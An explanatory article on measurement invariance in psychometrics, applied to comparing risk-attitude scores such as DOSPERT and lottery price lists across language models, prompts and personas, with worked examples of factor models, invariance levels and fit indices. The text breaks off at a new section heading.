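# Measurement invariance when comparing risk attitudes across AI models and personas

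## What a risk attitude score is and what a comparison assumes

A psychological test has measurement invariance when respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. Without it, a difference between two groups' scores may come from the test rather than from any difference between the groups. Psychologists use the idea when comparing groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because researchers give tests written for people to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and rank the models by their scores. One of the traits they test is risk attitude, which is how willing an agent is to accept a spread of possible outcomes instead of a sure one, given how risky it believes the option is.

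Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payment of 8 tokens and a gamble that pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, so it takes the gamble. An agent that prefers the sure 8 tokens is risk-averse, because it gives up two tokens of expected value to avoid uncertainty about the payoff. Choosing the gamble shows risk seeking only when the sure payment is above 10 tokens. For example, an agent that gambles when it could have 12 tokens for certain is risk-seeking, because it accepts a lower expected value in order to take the risk.

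A single choice gives little information about an agent's risk attitude. A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble over a sure 8, but so would a risk-seeking agent or a mildly risk-averse one that values the gamble at 9. Distinguishing them requires the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount an agent considers as good as the gamble. Here, a certainty equivalent below 10 means risk aversion, one above 10 means risk seeking, and the distance from 10 gives the degree.

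Even this number can be misleading. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that a person may take a small certain sum because she dislikes risk, or because she has no use for a large sum. Economic models often combine these two reasons into one parameter. Using abstract tokens that buy nothing outside the experiment reduces the problem somewhat.

### Choice tasks

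A risk attitude is a construct, which is psychologists' term for a property that nobody observes directly. An instrument is the questionnaire or choice task meant to measure a construct, together with the scoring rule, and an item is one question or choice within the instrument. Most instruments for risk attitude are either choice tasks, in which the respondent picks between options with stated payoffs, or self-reports, in which the respondent describes what it would do.

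Much of the work with choice tasks goes back to a price list that Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave to students and business school staff. It contains ten pairs of lotteries. In every pair Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10, so that B has much the wider spread. Within a pair the chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options, and it rises down the list from one in ten to certainty. Six of the ten pairs show the pattern:

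| Pair | Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral respondent chooses A four times and then switches to B. A risk-averse respondent stays with A for longer. The score is the number of times the respondent chooses A, the safe option. This count works as a score because most people switch once. In the first round, only 28 of 212 subjects ever went back from B to A.

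Holt and Laury also converted each count of safe choices into a range for r in the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), which gives how much a sum x is worth to the person who receives it. A person with r = 0 is risk-neutral, and a higher r means more risk aversion. Four safe choices correspond to an r between −0.15 and 0.15, and six correspond to an r between 0.41 and 0.68. About two thirds of the subjects made more than four safe choices.

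In that round, Holt and Laury drew one of the ten decisions at random and paid it out in real money. Subjects became sharply more risk-averse when the sums were multiplied by 20, 50 or 90 and paid in cash, but their behaviour hardly changed when the larger sums were hypothetical. A lottery given to a language model normally involves no cash, so the closest human comparison is with the hypothetical results.

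A certainty-equivalent ladder keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues used the 20-token gamble described above and offered sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. They put each of the eleven choices to a model 50 times, fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of sure choices at each step, and took the amount where the curve crosses 50% as the certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 on this ladder instead of 10, which is the result if it turns down 9 and accepts 10 and the curve crosses 50% halfway between. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57, which is clearly risk-averse, and the later GPT-5.6 had one of 9.49.

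### Self-reports

The most common self-report measure in this literature is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) introduced a version that lists 30 activities, six in each of five domains. Examples include putting a tenth of one's yearly income into a new business (financial), taking a weekend sky-diving class (recreational), openly disagreeing with an authority figure (social), having unprotected sex (health and safety), and having an affair with a married person (ethical). Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), and separately rate how risky each one seems, also from 1 to 7. Adding up the six ratings in a domain gives a score between 6 and 42.

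The second set of ratings is needed because someone who would never take the sky-diving class may avoid risk in general, or may just overestimate how many people sky-diving kills. Blais and Weber therefore define risk attitude as how much a person's rated likelihood of taking part falls as perceived risk rises. Among their 359 adult respondents, it fell by an average of 0.87 points for each additional point of perceived risk. The likelihood scores alone were a poor guide to a stable trait, because 87% of their variation was within the same person across domains, and differences in perceived risk accounted for more than half of that within-person variation.

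Studies of language models do not always keep both halves. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models a 50-item version with a five-point scale and scored them on likelihood alone. A high likelihood score records a model's stated readiness to take part, but does not show whether the model accepts the danger or fails to see it. Raw totals from versions with different numbers of items or scale points are also not on the same scale. Weber's laboratory offers the 30-item version on its web page for the instrument, *DOSPERT Scale*, and no longer recommends the previous version.

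### What differs between two models

A model family is a line of models from one developer that share a name and a general design but differ in size or generation. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, belong to one family and have roughly 8 and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Post-training is the further training that turns a program that only continues text into an assistant, for instance with sample answers or human ratings of replies. A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation to instruct the model. A persona is a character that a model is prompted to play, such as a prudent accountant or a professional gambler.

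Any of these may change a score. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the lowest band of a financial risk questionnaire to the highest by replacing a cautious prompt with an aggressive one, without changing the model's parameters.

People want to compare these scores for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues name financial services and healthcare among the fields that are considering language models for decisions under uncertainty. Mikaelson and colleagues offer their risk profiles to help people choose a model for agentic work, in which the model takes actions on a user's behalf, and warn that a model can fail its user by being too bold or too cautious. An investment firm that sees one model scored 7.6 and another 9.5 will probably conclude that the first is more careful, which is justified only if both scores mean the same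 thing.

### Two models with the same middling score

Suppose two models rate the six financial items of DOSPERT, three about investing and three about gambling. Model X weighs each activity's possible gains against its possible losses. It rates the investments 6, 6 and 5 and the bets 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 24. Model Y answers 4 every time because 4 is the middle of the scale. Its total is also 24, the midpoint between the lowest possible total, 6, and the highest, 42. By their totals, the two models have the same moderate attitude to financial risk. But Model Y's score carries no information about risk, because it would have answered 4 whatever the items described.

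Model Y is exaggerated, but some models come close to it on other questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every item, though not necessarily the middle one. In a survey of values, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model tended towards middle answers. It used an artificial respondent that always picks the middle answer as a baseline for scores that reflect no opinion. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" where earlier tests had forced a choice, and these neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the stated preferences, depending on the model. A neutral answer can be sincere, and none of these figures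 comes from a risk questionnaire, but they show why researchers need to check the individual answers before interpreting a middling total as moderation.

Zeng and colleagues expressed each model's DOSPERT total as a percentage of the maximum and described LLaMA 3.2-3b, at 61.2, as the most adventurous of the twelve models. A model that chose the middle option, 3 ("Not sure"), for all 50 items would score 60, only about a point lower. The total alone therefore cannot rule out that LLaMA 3.2-3b was unsure about nearly everything, but its domain scores can, because they range from 26 on ethical items to 80 on financial and recreational ones.

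Models that do respond to content can also differ despite having equal scores. All six models that Wang and colleagues tested with a neutrally worded prompt scored in the "average" band of the financial questionnaire. When the same models chose between lotteries, their best-fitting utility functions came from different mathematical families. One model's best-fitting function predicted 94% of its choices, while another's predicted only 60%.

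Such cases can't be settled by checking scores against a right answer, because no independent record exists of how risk-averse a model truly is. The same problem arises with people. Blais and Weber cite work from the 1960s in which different methods of measuring risk attitude sorted the same people differently. But researchers can at least compare people's scores with their conduct outside the test. For example, Blais and Weber report a study in which DOSPERT scores predicted estimated blood alcohol levels among Mexican high-school students.

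For a model, the nearest substitute is usually another test. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, describe a common shortcut in which a practitioner asks a model how it would act and treats the reply as a forecast of what it will do. One can check the forecast against a gambling task, but the task is also an instrument with its own format and scoring rule. If the two results disagree, there is no prior reason to treat either as the true value.

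A model may have no true risk attitude for a score to measure. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have genuine dispositions. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish a model's own attitude to risk, if it has one, from an attitude it adopts by imitating its users or anticipating their wishes. We can't tell from a test score which of these it reflects.

Even without a true value, researchers can examine whether answers relate to one another in the same way in the groups they want to compare, as psychologists have done for DOSPERT. Some of the 359 adults answered in English and others in French, and perceived risk had a stronger effect among the French speakers. Their likelihood fell by 1.04 points per point of perceived risk, against 0.72 among the English speakers. This might be a real difference in attitude, but it might equally come from the translation or the setting, since the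 French speakers answered in a laboratory and the English speakers online. Blais and Weber urge care in interpreting it. *Testing Invariance in Risk Taking*, a companion study with groups of the same size, examined whether DOSPERT and two related scales had the same structure of answers in both languages.

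## What measurement invariance requires, level by level

Researchers who check whether a scale works the same way in two groups rely on a definition that the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993. It compares the whole distribution of answers between groups, at each level of the construct. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the use of human tests for AI systems, write it as

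F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y and every group g. X is the set of answers, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the respondent's level of the construct, here its risk attitude. F is the distribution function, which gives the probability that an answer falls at or below any chosen value, and the vertical bar means "given". So if we already know a respondent's attitude, learning its group doesn't help us predict its answers.

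The groups are usually defined by nationality, sex or age band, but *Algorithms for measurement invariance testing* allows any characteristic of the person or context. On that reading, a language model's family, size or system prompt can each define a group.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance does not require the groups to score the same. Two models may get very different scores on an invariant test because their attitudes differ, and they may get the same score on a test without invariance despite that difference.

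Researchers can't apply the definition directly, because they would have to pick out respondents with the same attitude, and they can't observe attitudes. Instead, they assume a model of how attitude produces answers and check whether the model's parameters are the same in each group.

### The factor model

The simplest such model is a straight line plus noise:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the answer to item i. The intercept α_i is the expected answer at the reference level, ξ = 0. The loading λ_i is how many points the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one unit. The error ε_i covers everything else that moves the answer, such as a misreading or chance, and averages zero.

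Suppose DOSPERT's item about investing a tenth of one's income in a new business has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.8. A respondent at ξ = 1 will then answer 4.3 on average, on the scale from 1 to 7. Attitude has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one, often by setting the mean of ξ in one group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A respondent at ξ = 1 is then one standard deviation more willing to take risks than the average member of that group.

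Researchers estimate loadings from how answers vary together. If two items depend on ξ, respondents who give a high answer to one will tend to give a high answer to the other. Under the model, the covariance of the two items is λ_i × λ_j × the variance of ξ. Suppose the variance is 1, items 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.64, and item 3 has a covariance of 0.32 with each of them. The loadings must then be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. This works only if respondents differ. An item that gets the same answer every time has zero covariance with every other item, so researchers cannot distinguish its loading from zero.

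In this model, a group's average answer to item i is α_i + λ_i × the group's average attitude. Two groups' average answers can therefore differ because of their intercepts, their loadings, or their average attitudes. Someone comparing risk attitudes wants to measure only the difference in attitudes.

### The four levels

Leitgöb and colleagues describe a hierarchy of four levels, in which each level keeps the conditions of the one below and adds another.

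Configural invariance requires the same items to reflect the same factors in every group. A factor is an unobserved variable, like ξ, that makes the answers to several items rise and fall together. The loadings have to be large enough to matter (a common minimum is 0.3 or 0.4 on a standardised scale), but they may differ between groups. For example, one model's answers to all six of DOSPERT's financial items might rise and fall together. In another model, whose post-training discouraged gambling, the three investment items might form one factor and the three gambling items a second, unrelated one. The second model's financial total would then mix two attitudes, while the first model's would reflect only one. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) describes failures of invariance as signs that a construct has a different structure or meaning in different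 groups. Configural invariance alone doesn't justify comparing scores or relations between variables across groups, because the loadings and intercepts may still differ.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across groups. Suppose a cautious system prompt lowers the risk attitude ξ of two models by one unit each. If the items have a loading of 0.8 in model A and 0.4 in model B, the average answer falls by 0.8 points in A but only 0.4 points in B. Anyone who compares these raw changes will wrongly conclude that the prompt had half as much effect on B's attitude.

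Unequal loadings distort relations with other variables in the same way. The covariance between an item and the number of gambles a respondent accepts, for example, is the loading times the covariance between attitude and gambles, so halving the loading halves the apparent relation. If metric invariance holds, researchers can compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients between groups, but still not averages.

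Sühr and colleagues found a gap of this kind in personality research. They gave the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a 60-item personality inventory 100 times and treated each run as a separate respondent. One item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that factor was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in GPT-4's answers. Because the answers were standardised, the squared loading is the share of their variation that the factor explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

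This evidence is only suggestive. Sühr and colleagues extracted the loadings with principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated answers in a few components, and did not formally test whether the loadings were equal. They also had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 never varied its answer to them. It is also debatable whether 100 runs of one model count as 100 respondents.

Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Suppose models A and B have the same risk attitude, ξ = 0.5, and answer three items, each with a loading of 0.8. The intercepts are the same except on item 3, where B's is 0.6 higher.

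| Item | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Expected answer of A | Expected answer of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

B scores 0.2 points higher because the 0.6-point difference on one item is averaged over three items. Reading this as a difference in attitude would put B 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations above A, when the true difference is zero. The same item can also cancel out a real difference. If B's attitude were 0.25 standard deviations lower than A's, each of its expected answers would fall by 0.2 points, and the two models would have the same average.

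An intercept could shift like this if item 3 were about investing and model B had seen a lot of enthusiastic investment advice in training. Sühr and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's average score, but they think it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent. They argue that nobody should take measurement invariance between models for granted, because developers train their models on different data and to different degrees.

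If scalar invariance holds, researchers can compare the groups' average attitudes. But the test only detects intercept shifts in some items relative to the rest. If model B answered every item 0.6 points higher than its attitude warrants, the data would look exactly as if its attitude were 0.75 standard deviations higher (0.6 divided by the loading of 0.8). Detecting a habit of answering high on every item requires reverse-keyed items, on which a high answer indicates less willingness to take risks.

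Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, meaning that answers scatter equally widely around their expected value. A risk questionnaire would fail this requirement if two models both averaged 4 on an item but one answered 4 every time while the other ranged from 2 to 6. This could happen if the researcher ran the second model at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

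Leitgöb and colleagues note that strict invariance has no direct consequences for comparing averages or relations, and that most applied studies don't test it. But it brings the factor model closest to Meredith's definition, which concerns the whole distribution of answers, including their spread. It also matters when each model takes the questionnaire only once, because a model with more scatter in its answers is more likely to get an extreme total by chance.

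### Choices between two options

A lottery choice has only two possible answers, and a straight line describes it badly, since far enough along it would predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory, a family of models that psychologists use for such items, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. One common version is

P(risky) = Φ(a_j(θ − b_j))

P(risky) is the probability that the respondent takes the risky option in item j. θ (theta), like ξ, is the respondent's attitude, and higher values mean more willingness to take risks. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

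The difficulty b_j is the attitude at which a respondent takes the risky option half the time. A gamble against a sure 12 tokens has a higher difficulty than the same gamble against a sure 8, because a respondent must be more risk-seeking to turn down 12. The discrimination a_j is how steeply the probability of taking the risky option rises as attitude passes that point. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in the factor model, and discrimination corresponds to the loading.

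Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference between groups in the answers to one item among respondents with the same attitude. If only the difficulty differs, the DIF is uniform, which means that one group is less likely to take the risky option at every level of attitude. If the discrimination differs, the DIF is non-uniform, and its size or even its direction depends on the level of attitude. The following figures come from putting example values into the formula:

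| Attitude θ | Group 1 (a = 1, b = 0) | Uniform DIF (a = 1, b = 0.5) | Non-uniform DIF (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 7% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 69% |

A group with the higher difficulty looks more cautious than group 1 at all three levels. A model that tends to pick the first option might show this pattern on an item that lists the safe option first. A group with the lower discrimination looks bolder than group 1 if its true attitude is cautious, and more cautious if its true attitude is bold. This could happen if a model often miscalculates the payoffs, so that its choices depend less on its attitude.

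An average can hide non-uniform DIF. If both groups' attitudes are spread evenly around zero, both will take the risky option half the time overall, and the item will seem to work the same way in each group. The "multiple indicators, multiple causes" model, a common method for finding DIF, can also miss it. The model tests whether group membership affects an answer directly, beyond its effect through attitude. Leitgöb and colleagues list smaller samples among its advantages, but in its standard form it assumes equal loadings, so it finds only uniform DIF. Detecting non-uniform DIF requires an extra term that lets the effect of attitude on the answer differ between groups.

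### Testing the levels

Most researchers test for invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. "Confirmatory" means the researcher decides beforehand which items should reflect which factor. A program then estimates the parameter values that best reproduce the averages and covariances of the answers in all groups at once.

The researcher fits this model several times. In the configural version, each group has its own loadings and intercepts. The metric version forces the loadings to be equal across groups, the scalar version also forces the intercepts to be equal, and the strict version adds the error variances. An extra constraint can never improve the fit to the data, so the researcher has to judge whether the fit has worsened too much.

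The traditional measure of mismatch is chi-square (χ²), and the traditional test is whether χ² rises significantly from one version to the next. This test is often too demanding, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, and it depends on sample size. In a very large sample even a trivial difference between loadings becomes significant. Researchers therefore also look at fit indices, which put the mismatch on a more stable scale. The comparative fit index, or CFI, is

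CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the degrees of freedom, the number of averages, variances and covariances the model has to reproduce minus the number of parameters it estimates. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated. The best possible CFI is 1. Suppose χ² exceeds df by 2,000 in the baseline model, 40 in the configural version and 70 in the metric version. Requiring equal loadings then lowers the CFI from 0.980 to 0.965.

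Two other indices usually accompany it, and lower values of both indicate better fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom, per degree of freedom and adjusted for sample size. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies.

The usual cut-offs come from Chen, as reported in *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams*, which applies them to two groups. The CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 at any step, and the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015. The SRMR may rise by up to 0.030 when the loadings are set equal, but only by 0.015 at the scalar and strict steps. The fall of 0.015 in the example above would therefore count against metric invariance.

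These numbers come from simulations rather than theory. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) reports two simulation studies of how the indices change when loadings, intercepts or error variances differ between groups. The SRMR was more sensitive to unequal loadings than to unequal intercepts or error variances, which fits with its looser limit at the metric step. The CFI and RMSEA seemed equally sensitive to all three.

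Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, also simulated data that violated invariance and found that a limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI performed well. That is five times as strict as Chen's limit, so a scale whose CFI fell by 0.006 would pass Chen's and fail theirs. Neither limit shows how large the resulting error in the averages is, which is what someone comparing risk attitudes most needs to know.

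The cut-offs become harder to defend when there are many groups. Requiring every loading and intercept to be exactly equal is then very strict, and Leitgöb and colleagues report that exact equality is frequently rejected even where the differences are small and largely cancel out. Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, ran separate simulations for 10 to 50 groups with categorical items, which have a few fixed answers instead of a continuous range. Research on language models typically involves both many groups and categorical items. Meyer and colleagues' personality study had 56 models, which would exceed Sokolov's largest case if each model were treated as a group.

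Small samples cause a different problem, because they make the covariances unreliable. A 30-item scale has 435 pairs of items, and with 50 respondents many of their covariances will be inaccurate by chance. The model can then fit badly even if the scale works well, or the test can miss a real difference between groups.

A failed test also doesn't show why invariance failed. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) criticises multi-group factor analysis for this limitation and suggests that it may be one reason so few researchers test for invariance. If two language models fail at the scalar level, the analysis can identify the items with unequal intercepts, but researchers need further experiments to find out whether the cause is training data, a response bias or the wording of the items.

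### What the test changed for DOSPERT

Research on risk generally finds that men take more risks than women. Zhang, Foster and McKenna (2019), in *Is the DOSPERT gender invariant?*, asked whether men's and women's DOSPERT scores are comparable. They used a bifactor model, in which each item reflects both a general willingness to take risks and a factor specific to its domain. The scale failed at the configural level, so the structure of the answers differed between men and women. Even without the social items, the scale did not reach scalar invariance.

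Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap between men's and women's DOSPERT scores may come from how the two groups respond to the items rather than from a difference in risk attitude. DOSPERT averages are therefore not good evidence that men and women differ in risk attitude. The result does not show that their attitudes are the same, and other instruments might still reveal a difference.

A later study, *Measurement invariance of the Domain‐Specific Risk‐Taking (DOSPERT) scale*, grouped people by sex, race (white or not), and socioeconomic status (high or low). Its bifactor models did not meet generally accepted standards even for configural fit. The groups had only about 50 people each, so sampling noise may account for part of the failure. Still, the result agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, and DOSPERT's failure to work the same way across groups of people is a reason to doubt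 that it will do so across language models.

Other scales do pass. Hübner and Pfost (2026), in *Of Paper, Panels, and Pedagogy*, tested a ten-item scale of academic risk-taking, such as joining a seminar discussion on a difficult topic, with 1,259 German students. The scale reached strict invariance across academic disciplines, and between students the researchers recruited themselves and students from a commercial survey panel. Between paper and online questionnaires, it reached only partial invariance from the scalar level up, meaning some items needed separate parameters for paper and online. So for people, the way a questionnaire is delivered can change how some of its items work.

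Measurement invariance nevertheless often fails in psychology. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* covers 929 group comparisons in 96 articles, only 4% of which came with an invariance test. The paper also reports 174 new tests, of which only 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. In nearly half of the cases without configural invariance, the groups seemed to differ in the number of factors.

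Researchers disagree about how much a failure of invariance matters in practice, and Yang and Ma (2026) describe both sides in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. Welzel and colleagues argue that worries about a lack of invariance may go too far and that comparisons can still be valid without full equivalence. Meuleman and colleagues respond that a lack of invariance can distort averages, rankings and relations in ways that are hard to tell from real differences.

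Yang and Ma's own results give some support to both. They reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists with 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions, in which metric invariance held but scalar invariance did not. They then recalculated the scores with a method that tolerates some unequal loadings and intercepts. The method worked for only two of the scale's four factors, and 62 of the 68 places changed rank. Most of this reordering came from dropping the other two factors. When Yang and Ma compared adjusted and unadjusted scores on the same two factors, 36 places changed rank, typically by one position but in one case by 11. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.995. For these two factors, the failure of scalar invariance hardly affected which countries ranked near the top or bottom, but it often changed the order of countries close in rank.

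## Who counts as a respondent when the subject is a model

Invariance tests start from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item, and the rows have to differ. With people, a researcher can easily get such a table by having several hundred of them each fill in the questionnaire once. A single language model can fill it in thousands of times, so the researcher has to decide whether to count it as thousands of respondents or one. That decision determines what the covariances describe.

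### One model, many runs

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so it answers the same prompt the same way every time, apart from small computational irregularities. A hundred runs give a hundred identical rows of data, with no covariances from which to estimate the factor loadings.

Raising the temperature doesn't always make a model's answers vary between runs. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At each setting, most items got the same answer in every run. Lottery choices also lack variation if a model takes the safe option in every run at one step of a price list and in none at the next.

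When a model's answers vary between runs, the variation reflects its uncertainty about the next word. Suppose a model answers a DOSPERT item with 3 in 10% of runs, 4 in 70% and 5 in 20%. Its expected answer is 4.1. More runs estimate that value more precisely, but they don't add respondents with different risk attitudes. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, checked this for the seven models whose answer probabilities were available. Averages over 30 runs had a mean correlation of 0.999 with the expected answers calculated from those probabilities.

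The factor model shows the consequence for an invariance test. For run r of model m it becomes

X_imr = α_i + λ_i ξ_m + ε_imr

The attitude ξ_m has no run subscript r because it is constant across a model's runs. The covariance of two items across those runs is therefore the covariance of their errors and does not depend on the loadings. A model with loadings of 0.8 and a model with loadings of 0.1 could have identical run-to-run covariances.

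If the researcher asks every item in a fresh conversation, even the errors should be unrelated, since nothing carries over from one item to the next. Row 17 of the table then holds answers from 60 separate conversations, grouped only by their row number. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, its earlier answers are part of the text it continues. A run that happens to begin with a bold answer may continue with more bold answers, which will make the items covary.

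Some researchers count each run of a model as a respondent. They treat the model as a distribution over many individuals, learned from text by many people, and each run as a draw from that distribution. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) made this assumption in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*. They also point out that if a model is more like an individual, researchers cannot validate an instrument on that model alone.

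The evidence on how much runs differ favours treating runs of one model as repeated tests of one respondent. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), statistical classifiers trained on models' questionnaire answers correctly identified the model behind an unseen run about 81 to 83% of the time. This doesn't rule out small differences in attitude between runs, but runs from one model clearly aren't a sample from the whole range of models.

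### Four designs

Researchers can get the variation they need from four sources, each of which gives the covariances a different meaning.

| Respondent | What the covariances show | Invariance question it can answer | What it can confuse with attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model, counted once | Which answers rise and fall together from model to model | Do the items work the same way in different kinds of model, such as small and large ones? | General answering habits and common ancestry |
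| Each run of one model | Which answers shift together by chance | Do two models' answers scatter equally widely? | Sampling noise and consistency with earlier answers |
| One model under each of many prompts | Which answers shift together when the wording, order or instructions change | Do the items react equally in two models to the same changes? | Sensitivity to wording and obedience to instructions |
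| Each persona that one model plays | Which answers go together in the characters it portrays | Do the items work the same way when two models play the same characters? | Knowledge and stereotypes about people |

Counting each model as one respondent comes closest to testing people, and the 56 models of Meyer and colleagues are a sample of this kind. Finding enough models is difficult. Standard confirmatory factor analysis needs more respondents than items in each group, so a comparison of small and large models on the 30-item DOSPERT needs at least 31 of each, and many more for reliable estimates. The design also can't test invariance between two named models, because each contributes only one row of data. An investment firm choosing between two models would have to assume that both belong to populations in which the test works.

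Prompt variants avoid the shortage of models, but what the results mean depends on what the prompts change. If they only reword the items or reorder the options, the attitude should stay the same, and any change in the answers is measurement error. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues ran such checks on 17 models with tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found moderate reliability across item and prompt variations. This result helps in judging how far to trust a score, but it doesn't give the items' loadings on an attitude.

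If the prompts ask for caution or boldness instead, the researcher can compare how far each item moves in two models. If an item rises by 0.8 points in one model and 0.4 in the other, metric invariance could have failed, or the second model may follow the instruction less closely, in which case its attitude moved less and the loadings could be equal. It is better evidence of a failure if one item moves less relative to the others, since following the instruction less closely should reduce the movement of every item.

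Sühr and colleagues (2023) created variation another way, by fixing the answer to the first item at one of its five options and letting the model answer the remaining 59 in the same conversation. The covariances from this design show how the first answer affects the later ones, which has no obvious counterpart in a human sample.

Personas produce much more variation, and a researcher can create as many as a factor analysis needs. If two models play the same 300 characters, a multi-group analysis can treat each model as a group and test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across them. A researcher can also group the personas by a trait such as age, comparing old characters with young ones. Neither test shows that the two models' default characters, the ones they show without a persona, are comparable.

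The covariances in a persona study also depend on what the model has learned about people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict each person's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales but exaggerated them, even after a correction for measurement error. A model playing personas could likewise exaggerate how closely willingness to gamble goes with willingness to skydive. The domains of DOSPERT would then form one strong factor, whether or not the model's own choices followed that pattern.

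### Structure between models and within one model

Items that rise and fall together across models need not do so within any one of them. The following invented ratings, on DOSPERT's scale from 1 to 7, come from three models that each answer one item about investing and one about betting under three prompts:

| Model | Investor prompt: invest, bet | Neutral prompt: invest, bet | Gambler prompt: invest, bet |
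|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| B | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| C | 7, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |

The models' averages for investing and betting have a correlation of +1. Model A is cautious about both and model C is bold about both, perhaps because their developers trained them to be cautious to different degrees. Within each model the correlation is −1, because the investor prompt raises investing and lowers betting, and the gambler prompt does the reverse. Pooling all nine rows gives a correlation of 0.6, which matches neither the correlation across models nor the correlation across prompts within a model.

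A factor found by comparing models describes how those models differ. It need not correspond to anything inside a single model that drives its answers about both investing and betting, and it doesn't predict that a prompt that makes the model bolder about investing will also make it bolder about betting. Likewise, even if one model's personas show a clear factor of general risk-taking, the default characters of two models may differ only on investing.

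Counting each run as a respondent also inflates the sample. Contreras put 300 items to 25 models 30 times each and used half of the runs for the first factor analysis. That gave 375 rows, which a program would normally treat as 375 respondents. He weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once, then repeated the analysis on the 25 models' average answers. The factors were almost the same, which shows that they reflected differences between models rather than noise between runs.

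### Models with common ancestors

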